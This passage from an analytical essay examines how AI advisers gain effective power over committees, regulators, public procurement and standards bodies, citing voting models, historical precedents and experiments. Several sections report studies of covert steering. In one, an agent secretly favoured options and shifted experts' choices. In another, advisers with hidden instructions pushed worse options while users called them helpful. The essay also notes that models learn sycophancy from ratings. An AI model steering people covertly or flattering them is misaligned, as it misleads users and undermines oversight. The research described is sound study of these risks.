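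| AI reviewers, always voting together | Minimal coalitions that can form | Of these, all human | Humans the AI side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair has two-fifths of the votes but wins much more often than that suggests. If each human is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that at least one of them agrees with the pair is:

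1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

In the original committee, each reviewer would have been on the winning side 11 times in 16. For the three remaining humans, that falls to 10 in 16, so they would probably not notice much difference. With a third AI system, the human votes no longer affect the outcome, although the humans still attend, vote and sign. Moon and Boudreaux call this the end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

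The example depends on the AI systems always agreeing. If they disagreed as often as people do, all ten coalitions could still form, and two humans who always voted together would be just as powerful as the AI pair. The definition of the end state is also questionable because it doesn't mention AI. A committee of five humans that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five members. A regulator would therefore have to look at who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

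*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives competition as the reason an agency would make the third replacement. Organisations that keep humans in roles that machines perform better will fall behind those that don't, so human influence can shrink without any AI system seeking power. A regulator faces less competition than a company, but a backlog and a smaller budget may put similar pressure on it. Reversing the change may be hard if reviewers have lost practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse unaided after about ten minutes of AI help.

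### Who draws up the shortlist

An AI system can control the agenda without having a vote. Suppose the five human reviewers stay and could approve the patch, approve it with a ban on selling patients' readings, or refuse it, but an AI system first reduces these three options to a shortlist of two.

- Two reviewers like the patch. They would prefer plain approval, then approval with the ban, then refusal.
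- Two worry about life insurers. They want the ban, and would rather refuse the patch than approve it without one.
- One thinks that nobody could enforce the ban and that false reassurance is worse than none. This reviewer prefers refusal, then plain approval, then approval with the ban.

| Shortlist | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, or approve with the ban | 3–2 | Approve |
| Approve with the ban, or refuse | 4–1 | Approve with the ban |
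| Approve, or refuse | 2–3 | Refuse |

Any of the three outcomes can win, depending on which option is missing. Everyone votes honestly, and all ten minimal coalitions still consist of humans, so someone who only counted votes would find nothing wrong.

I chose the reviewers' preferences to make this happen.

The three options form a circle in which each loses to one of the others. If one option could beat both rivals, an AI system could stop it from winning only by leaving it off the list. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an older article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes theoretical work in which whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial influence over people who vote sincerely, but much less over people who vote strategically. It argues that the agendas real legislatures use give the agenda setter more power than that work assumed, even when people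 vote strategically.

Reviewers can also ask for a missing option if they think of it. Everyone at a veto point knows that refusal is possible, so an AI adviser could hardly hide it. A missing condition is harder to spot, and a missing fact is harder still. Agenda control over technology decisions is therefore more likely to work by leaving out facts and conditions than by leaving out refusal.

### The Chancellor Trap

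In *The Chancellor Trap*, the political scientist Xuechen Niu (2026) finds a precedent in imperial China, where emperors had the final say but depended on officials for nearly everything they knew. Niu argues that power moved to whoever controlled the flow of documents, the drafting of replies and the signals of good performance, and that AI systems are taking over these three functions.

Routing is the control of which documents arrive, and when. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors sent military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports went first. If a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision. Niu compares this to software that searches a large collection, scores each document for similarity to the question,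 and passes only the top few to a language model. The user sees what the search returned but usually doesn't know what it left out.

In Ming China, the people who drafted the emperor's replies gained power because an earlier emperor had tried to keep it all for himself. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister, but then could not get through the paperwork. His successors relied on secretaries who attached a proposed reply to each document on a slip of paper. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write another. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Rejecting a draft took more effort than approving it, because the emperor then had to work out the answer himself.

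Niu illustrates performance signals with a story about a chancellor of the Qin dynasty who brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, officials knew that agreement mattered more than accuracy. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable, confident answers highly, so a model may learn to give answers that please its users even when they are untrue. A regulator could create the same problem by judging an AI adviser on how often reviewers accept its drafts.

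The comparison is useful because it does not require the AI system to want anything. Power shifts to the adviser whenever checking the advice takes much more work than signing it. But unlike an emperor, an agency can, without risking retaliation, run the same search again with different settings or ask a second system to argue against the first.

Niu also thinks that blame discourages people from overriding advice. An official who wrongly rejects a recommendation has to answer for it alone, while one who accepts it can blame the system. This is plausible, but one of Niu's own cases suggests the opposite. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American court punished a lawyer who had submitted a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. If courts and employers regularly do that, people have a strong reason to check the advice.

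Niu tests one implication of the theory, that failures become less visible as governments process more of their work digitally. The test uses 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, each for one country in one year. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures, contains any incident for that country and year. The predictor is the country's score in the previous year on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1.

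Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of an incident, a result just short of statistical significance. A stricter version was significant, but it used only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. The index did not predict how many incidents a country had once it had any.

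The main weakness is that fewer recorded failures may reflect fewer actual failures. Niu concedes that a bureaucracy would produce the same clean record whether it solved problems or hid them. The predictor is also a poor measure of whether officials rely on AI advice, because it tracks things like whether citizens can renew a licence online.

To support the more worrying reading, Niu cites two scandals in countries with advanced digital government. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud, and officials pursued the families it flagged. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically claimed back welfare payments and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Both did great harm before the public understood what was happening. They show that a system with no known problems can still be failing, but we know about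 them because they came to light, and we can't infer from them how many other systems were working well. Harsh policies also caused much of the damage, so a careful official in either system would have had to challenge the rules as well as the software.

### Experiments on following AI advice

Whether reviewers would sign whatever an AI system drafts depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as Niu's account of drafting would predict. People who liked AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

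Older studies are less consistent. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew and cared little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore come from people hurrying through tasks that bore them.

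Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did include public officials in a well-known set of three studies from the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second study, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination.

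Training seems to help people reject AI advice that is plainly wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI system gave the wrong answer, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. Even the cadets sometimes followed wrong advice on easy questions, and reviewers of new technology usually face harder ones.

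Expertise can also make people slower to delegate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less because they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. A manager who counted only finished work would have favored the people more likely to get it wrong. The sample is small, but a regulator working to a deadline would face the same trade-off between finishing more and checking more carefully.

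These studies mostly test whether people notice errors. But much of a gatekeeper's work is choosing between answers when the evidence supports more than one. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, tested that kind of choice. The researchers gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, data from a fictional farming cooperative. The participants used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to estimate whether an advisory programme raised productivity. They also had to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

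The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin and secretly told the agent which option to favour. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

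The coin toss makes this a clean test, because the agent's preference carried no information about which option was better. Participants chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have meant no influence. Put another way, they chose an option in about 86 per cent of cases when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it favoured the alternative:

86 − 14 = 72 percentage points

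Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neither experience nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

The agent influenced the final recommendation less directly. When it favoured expanding or ending the programme, the recommendation moved by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the coin tosses on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis, which Herdağdelen and colleagues call exploratory, suggests that the agent mattered most before anybody reached the official question, when it helped settle what to measure and how.

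Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A written justification is therefore poor evidence that a human made the judgment. In a real cooperative, the board would have received a report signed by an expert, with little to indicate that an AI system had shaped it.

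There are reasons for caution. The result affected nobody's farm, and since both options were defensible, going along with the agent was a reasonable way to save time. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent also improved the work in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An agency that banned such help to protect its independence would make more mistakes.

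An adviser with a hidden aim can do more obvious damage. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each choice had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Most people still called these advisers helpful, so users' satisfaction is a bad way to check whether an adviser is serving them. The participants were consumers making unfamiliar choices, and the 38-point shift may overstate the effect on a professional reviewer.

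People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. A hospital that measured only how often radiologists overrode the AI system would see that they had plenty of control, but would miss the patients who would have done better if the radiologists had relied more on its predictions.

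## Public purchasing

A large public buyer can say in advance what it wants, and companies will often build it, whereas a drug reviewer can only judge what a company submits. Governments in rich countries spend around an eighth of national income on goods and services. Their purchasing offices write the specification, which lists what a product must do, and score the bids, and they can reject all of them.

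A refusal binds only the buyer, but a specification can also change what other customers get.

### Safety features in government cars

In the early 1960s American carmakers sold most safety equipment as an optional extra, and no federal law set general safety standards for cars. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, had held hearings on car safety since 1956 but could not get such a law through Congress. He settled for a narrower law, signed in August 1964, that required the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, to set safety standards for the government's own cars.

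In mid-1965, the GSA published seventeen requirements for cars of the 1967 model year. They included a dual braking system, so that a leak in one circuit would leave the other working, and a steering column that would collapse in a crash instead of impaling the driver. The GSA also required padded dashboards, hazard flashers and a standard order of gears for automatic cars. The agency relied heavily on recommendations from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose committees included many of the carmakers' engineers, so it asked for little that the industry could not already build.

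Federal agencies bought well under 1 per cent of the roughly nine million new cars sold each year. Manufacturers made several of the features standard on their 1966 models and most of the others standard in 1967, though they could have built a special version for the agencies instead. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted the new steering column to their 1967 cars, and Ford followed a year later. Charles Kahane of the federal road safety agency later estimated that such columns cut a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by about 12 per cent.

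Congress passed a general car safety law in September 1966 and gave officials until the end of January 1967 to issue the first national standards. They had less than five months, so they had to start from existing standards, and the GSA's list was an obvious model. The national standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

The dates suggest that the government's purchasing power accounts for only part of the change. The 1966 and 1967 models did have features that no general law yet required, but carmakers were also under other pressure. States had been passing seat-belt laws, senators questioned the heads of General Motors in July 1965 about how little the company spent on safety, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. By the spring of 1966, any manufacturer could see a law coming. Purchasing probably brought the features forward by a year or two and gave Congress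 a list that engineers had already worked through, but a law was needed to bind every manufacturer.

The seventeen requirements already defined what counted as a safe car, so officials who ordered cars under the new rules had little left to decide about safety.

### The steps of a tender

A tender is a formal competition for a contract. Most tenders have the same five steps, and AI has a role in nearly all of them.

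| Step | What it settles | Where AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | What exists and what it costs | Sorting past spending, answering suppliers' questions |
| Specification | What the product must do, and how much each criterion counts | Drafting the requirements |
| Scoring | How well each bid meets them | Summarising bids, checking compliance, flagging strengths and weaknesses |
| Award | Who gets the contract, if anyone | Officially nothing, because a named official decides |
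| Protest | Whether the buyer followed its own rules | Drafting complaints, sometimes with invented precedents |

A regional health service that wants fewer people with heart failure to end up in hospital could ask bidders for exactly that. The heart-monitoring patch discussed earlier would then compete with connected bathroom scales, which detect the weight gain that often comes before a crisis, and with weekly calls from a nurse. If the service instead asked for a wearable device that records breathing overnight, only makers of patches and similar devices could bid.

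Suppose the service gives 70 per cent of the marks for quality and 30 per cent for price, and the cheapest bid gets full marks for price. The patch earns 90 out of 100 for quality and costs $400 per patient. The scales earn 75 and cost $150.

Patch: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 × (150 ÷ 400) = 74.25

Scales: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 100 = 82.5

The scales win, and would lose only if quality counted for more than about 81 per cent of the marks. But if the specification requires a record of breathing, the evaluators never score the scales, and however careful they are, they can only choose between patches. Buyers also choose the weights at this early stage, since they usually announce them before bids arrive.

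An AI adviser could add the breathing requirement without a hidden aim. If it drafts the requirements from suppliers' brochures, and patch makers publish the most, it may end up describing a patch. The agent in the farming experiment also mattered most when it helped decide what to measure.

AI seems to be most common in the early steps of public purchasing. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD survey of AI systems in public purchasing. Of these systems, 54 per cent supported planning and the work before a tender, 31 per cent supported the tender itself, and 4 per cent helped with operations. These are shares of systems, so they don't measure how many contracts the systems affected or how closely officials followed them.

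Scoring can still favour a technology that the specification never mentioned. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) describes a services contract for which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration accepted a 15 per cent higher price from a contractor that planned to keep documents up to date with Google's Gemini. A competitor protested that the criteria did not mention AI. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears such protests, decided that the criteria were related closely enough to AI. Human buyers here used the contract to encourage the spread of AI.

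### What American agencies disclose

In one tender, US Special Operations Command told bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make all final judgments. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* objects that those strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for choosing a winner. The law firm also points out that the tool does not save its output, so nobody could later compare it with what the officials signed.

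Civilian agencies have to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The White House budget office, OMB, also requires them to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant legal effects. Timm found more than 50 uses of AI in purchasing or related administration in the 2026 lists, only one of which agencies had labelled high-impact.

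Timm thinks any use of AI to evaluate bids deserves the label. He litigates bid protests for contractors, who would benefit from more disclosure, and his count includes drafting tools that may not meet the definition. But the count also includes a health department tool for "co-drafting technical evaluation documents", which sounds very close to scoring bids.

The lists may be unreliable because agencies compile them themselves, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are unsure what to report. Employees may also use chatbots without permission. National Law Review warns that AI-assisted evaluation can introduce factual errors or criteria that the tender never stated.

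The clearest American example involves cancelling contracts rather than awarding them. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used AI models to decide which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica reported that June that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged over 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research.

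The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and Lavingia said that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. ProPublica could not establish how many of the cancelled contracts the department would have kept without the program. But the department had about 90,000 contracts, and a list of 2,000 influences which ones staff look at first. Lavingia had also defined what counted as dispensable, in his instructions to the models, before any official opened a contract. The program made it easier to cancel contracts, so officials can lose control of refusals as well as approvals when they use AI advice.

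### Salient CRGT and Trax

Losing bidders have begun to allege that AI evaluated their proposals. In two prominent American cases, nobody has yet established that it did.

Salient CRGT offered to run cloud services for the government's background-check system for $550 million and lost to a rival that bid $472 million. Its protest alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient did not respond. In a footnote to *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), GAO therefore dismissed the allegation as abandoned, without examining whether the agency had used AI. Salient would probably have lost anyway, because GAO found that even the highest possible ratings would only have matched those of a cheaper competitor.

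The Army chose Southwest Range Services, the existing contractor, to support testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico for about $450 million. Trax International had offered to do the work for $29.4 million less. Both companies got the top rating for capability, but the evaluators credited Southwest Range with more strengths and gave Trax a weakness. They wrote that Trax planned to reorganise staff by "mirroring" the range's structure. Trax disputed this, saying its proposal used the word only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake.

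GAO denied Trax's protest in May 2026, in a decision that doesn't discuss AI. The Army had called the weakness a "harmless error", and GAO agreed in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) that it did not hurt Trax's chances, because the official who made the award never mentioned it when he explained why the rival was better. GAO also checked several strengths credited to Southwest Range against that company's proposal and found them reasonable.

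Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax's complaint describes the weakness as a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. Trax argues that removing the weakness could have changed the award because the difference in price was so large. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army has said that the deciding official did not use AI, but Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

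The Army has therefore admitted the mistake, but its cause is unknown. An AI system may not have been responsible, since people also misread proposals or confuse one with another, and the Army had received three. Still, the Army's statement about the deciding official covers only his formal authority. Trax says that he simply adopted the board's findings. If so, whoever drafted those findings had much of the effective authority, and that could include an AI system. GAO's test is poorly suited to detecting this, because GAO used the official's own written explanation to judge whether he had relied on the error. Such explanations may leave out an AI system's influence, as the experts in the farming experiment rarely mentioned the agent in theirs.

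Even a victory for Trax would do little for people who object to a technology. Bid protests protect companies that might have won the contract, and patients and taxpayers have no standing to bring them. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Intelligence Contract Protest Rejected for a Lack of Harm* (2026), the court ruled that a company could not challenge an Army award because the Army had disqualified the company's bid. In an earlier case, summarised by Pillsbury, the court criticised the market research the Army did before buying power units for aircraft without a competition. That protest also failed, because the supplier that brought it had no standing.

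The Salient and Trax disputes also concern services. They can show how AI might distort a choice between suppliers, but the government had already decided what to buy.

### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would oversee public purchasing. He said the aim was to reduce corruption. Brojka cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials.

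Diella was appointed well before the software for the work was in place. Parliament had amended the purchasing law in 2024 to let AI help draft tenders, support electronic auctions, automatically freeze a tender after a complaint and monitor contracts. But Brojka, writing in May 2026, understood that the government would buy a separate AI system for these tasks, and described the announcement about Diella as bordering on public relations.

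Rama gave his own account at a press conference that month, transcribed in the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. He said that experts had written 450 pages of technical requirements for the new system, the World Bank had raised no objection, and the government was ready to start building. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, draft specifications and evaluate offers. Anyone who objected could have the whole process reviewed by hand. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that he had also promised that committees would always make the final decision.

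How much the committees would decide depends on whether they check the work when nobody complains. If they review it only after an objection, the plan is close to the fifth degree of delegation, where the AI system's decision stands by default. Objections are also more likely to concern scoring than the specification, because a company that loses has a reason to dispute its marks. But if every bidder sells patches, none will point out that bathroom scales would have been enough.

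The system still appeared unfinished in November 2026. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj wants to bring AI into purchasing by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that Rama announced on 17 November that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in the new system. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), he said the same day that everything goes through Diella. But earlier that month he still described purchasing run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026).

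### Less corruption and better records

Purchasing by humans also has serious faults. A corrupt official can write a specification that only one company can meet, or mark down a rival without a proper reason. A purchasing expert Brojka interviewed thinks AI could make scoring more objective by giving evaluators more precise questions and replacing words like "sufficient" with numbers.

Several countries already use AI to look for fraud or audit spending. Brazil's federal comptroller developed a system called Alice that searches for signs of fraud in real time. Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to make up for a shortage of staff and money, and a group in Spain built an early-warning system for suspicious tenders. These tools can strengthen a veto point, because an auditor who learns of a rigged tender before the award can still stop it.

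A government can still buy the wrong technology through an honest tender. Brojka warns that an AI system trained on past tenders could learn to favour companies that won through bribery. Governments can also make progress without AI. By Rama's figures, 23.5 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bidder before the country built its AI system, compared with a European Union average of 32.3 per cent. Rama credited savings particularly to a central purchasing body that had taken over tenders from ministries.

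The argument about records is stronger. When a committee discusses bids in person, it often leaves little record beyond the final document. Software can save each draft of a specification, the sources behind it and every change to a score. Ira Rushing, a lawyer who spoke to Federal News Network, thinks agencies now have to prove that a human "meaningfully reviewed" what AI produced. He expects the Trax case to produce a lot of news if the court orders the Army to hand over its records.

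With a complete log, the court could probably settle quickly whether AI invented the weakness. Special Operations Command would not have such a log, because its tool discards its output. But an auditor trying to find out how a government came to choose one technology over another would need the drafts of the specification more than the scores. In the health service's case, the drafts would show whether a doctor, a supplier or an AI adviser first wrote that the device had to record breathing overnight.

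## Technical standards

A health service that buys heart-monitoring patches will probably require bidders to follow a named technical standard for sending readings, rather than spell out the method itself. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) defines a standard as a document that specifies requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Engineers write most standards, usually on their employers' time, through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its electrical counterpart the IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

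Most standards are voluntary, but insurers may refuse to cover equipment that doesn't meet the relevant one, and large buyers may refuse to consider it. Laws also refer to standards. The European Commission can ask the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one. Their *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) explains that the request sets out what the standard must contain and when it is due. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer can ignore the standard but must then prove compliance another way, which usually costs more.

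Internet standards work similarly. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, points out that these standards are not laws, although many regulations refer to or rely on them.

### From proposal to appeal

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and those that want to work on a subject join the committee for it. If the patch company wanted its data format in an ISO standard, it would normally ask its national body to propose one. The form for one recent proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, states that the committee may reject or send back a proposal that lacks adequate justification. *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* sets out the steps that follow a proposal.

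| Step | What it takes to pass | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the committee members voting, and four or five countries willing to send experts | Vote no, or decline to send anyone |
| Committee draft | Consensus, in the judgment of the committee's leaders | Comment and suggest new wording, usually within eight weeks |
| Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of the committee members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Vote no, with technical reasons, within twelve weeks |
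| Final draft (often skipped) | The same majorities | Vote no within eight weeks, though it is too late to change the technical content |
| Appeal | A decision by a higher board | Argue, within three months, that the committee broke the rules or harmed trade, safety, health or the environment |

Countries outside the committee have the most power at the enquiry draft stage, because every ISO member can vote. Suppose 24 committee members and 10 other countries vote, and 16 of the committee members, exactly two-thirds, and all ten other countries say yes. The draft passes with 8 of 34 votes against, or 23.5 per cent. If one of the ten switches to no, 9 of 34 votes are against, or 26.5 per cent, and the draft fails because more than a quarter of the votes are negative.

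ISO defines consensus as general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't need unanimity. Because opposition has to be sustained, the rule favours people who can keep attending meetings. A delegation that raises a valid problem once and misses the next three meetings has probably lost the argument.

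ISO does not count a no vote that comes without technical reasons. Guidelines from the IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA (2025), require a comment on specific material to name the clause, line or figure and identify a specific issue. IEEE SA also promises to consider the positions of interested parties, and lets them appeal if a decision would directly harm them.

The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus" rather than formal votes, and the chairs of a working group decide whether the group has reached it. Anyone who disagrees can appeal, first to the chairs and then to the IETF's leadership, which clarified the procedure in a statement, IESG (2025). Marcelo Santos presented preliminary research to the *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group* of the IRTF, the IETF's sister organisation for research. It suggests that a draft's fate depends largely on an earlier step,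 whether a working group adopts it.

### The NSA's ciphers at ISO

In the best-known fight over an encryption standard, critics of the Clipper chip could comment but had no vote. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Nearly all of the roughly 300 public comments opposed it, but the Commerce Department made it a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. It failed afterwards because hardly anybody wanted phones that used it, so it is a poor example of a veto.

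Critics of Simon and Speck did have votes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed these two families of ciphers, which are methods of scrambling data, for small devices such as sensors. It published them in June 2013, the month newspapers began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Some of those documents suggested that the agency had tried to weaken encryption standards. Cryptographers already suspected a back door in a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and ISO had adopted.

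American delegates proposed the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck for an ISO and IEC standard on encryption for small devices, and the committee argued about them for around three and a half years. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. One Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said he didn't trust the designers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them. The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, but the committee still rejected the proposal at a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018.

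The opponents had no proof of a back door, but they complained that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices. The burden of proof was therefore on the applicant, as it was with thalidomide. It is harder to say whether the refusal was wise, because nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers.

The rejection in Wuhan was also narrow in scope. Later in 2018, another ISO and IEC committee included both ciphers in standards for radio tags. Google had planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones but designed an alternative that year. Wider distrust of the NSA may have mattered as much to Google as the Wuhan vote.

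### Rules on AI-drafted text

ISO and the IEC have relaxed their rules quickly. Earlier ISO guidance banned AI-generated text in its content, while IEC (2025) allowed it only from tools that the IEC provided. The two organizations had published a joint version by late June 2026, according to *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the American national body.

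The new version, IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, groups tools by who supplies them. Participants may use their own chatbots for research, brainstorming and emails, but not on the text of a standard. They may use tools from ISO or the IEC to edit a draft, translate it or chart its data. They may also be allowed to use tools from national bodies for these tasks, but many of those tools are still being piloted. Nobody may use AI as a substitute for taking part or making decisions. The list of permitted uses gives only examples, and it doesn't mention sorting or answering ballot comments, the task that would matter most to an objector.

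Other bodies' rules differ widely. ESTA, a small American body that writes standards for the entertainment industry, forbids AI in drafts, in public comments and in the reasoning behind votes. *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), from the advisory board of the web standards body W3C, lets individuals choose whether to use AI and holds them responsible for the result. The IRTF, the IETF's research arm, requires people to disclose significant amounts of AI-generated text and does not let them list an AI system as an author, according to its *rasprg Meeting Notes*. The IEEE's disclosure rule for journal articles, described in IEEE (2025), doesn't cover standards. Little is public about how CEN and CENELEC treat AI-drafted text, although they adopt many ISO and IEC standards as their own.

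In August 2026 the IETF was still arguing about the use of AI in its own discussions. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) recommends that it develop guidelines for emails and other discussion. The paper began with a mailing-list dispute in which one person described using AI to express ideas and another stopped reading. Chong Feng, whose first language isn't English, uses AI to find relevant threads, then reads the messages and forms a view before asking it for an English draft. Stephen Farrell thinks that a reader who suspects a message is mostly machine output can only treat it as spam, but he accepts that this won't work if such messages become common.

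### How much AI the committees use

There is little evidence of actual use, and most of it comes from the IETF, which works in public. In *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, Jiménez (2026) examined 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. His program computes statistics such as average word length from a sample of each draft, then uses four AI models to rate the prose. He found a small amount of machine-like style and no clear growth.

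Jiménez admits that this is a weak measurement. Technical prose is formal and repetitive even when people write it, and the program flags non-native English more often, whether or not the writer used AI. Scores also varied by subject, with groups working on abstract frameworks scoring highest and groups specifying exact byte layouts lowest. The method could also miss AI use, because he told the models to lean towards "probably human" and an author who edits an AI draft carefully may leave no trace. We can't tell from the scores how many drafts began with a prompt.

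Participants' accounts are more dramatic. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a July 2026 presentation, Nottingham said that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some participants appeared to be bots. In *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, a February email, Job warned of a "volumetric attack", because such text takes the sender little effort and the readers a lot. These are impressions, and complaints about long emails don't contradict a study of drafts. A few prolific senders could also exhaust a group without changing the average.

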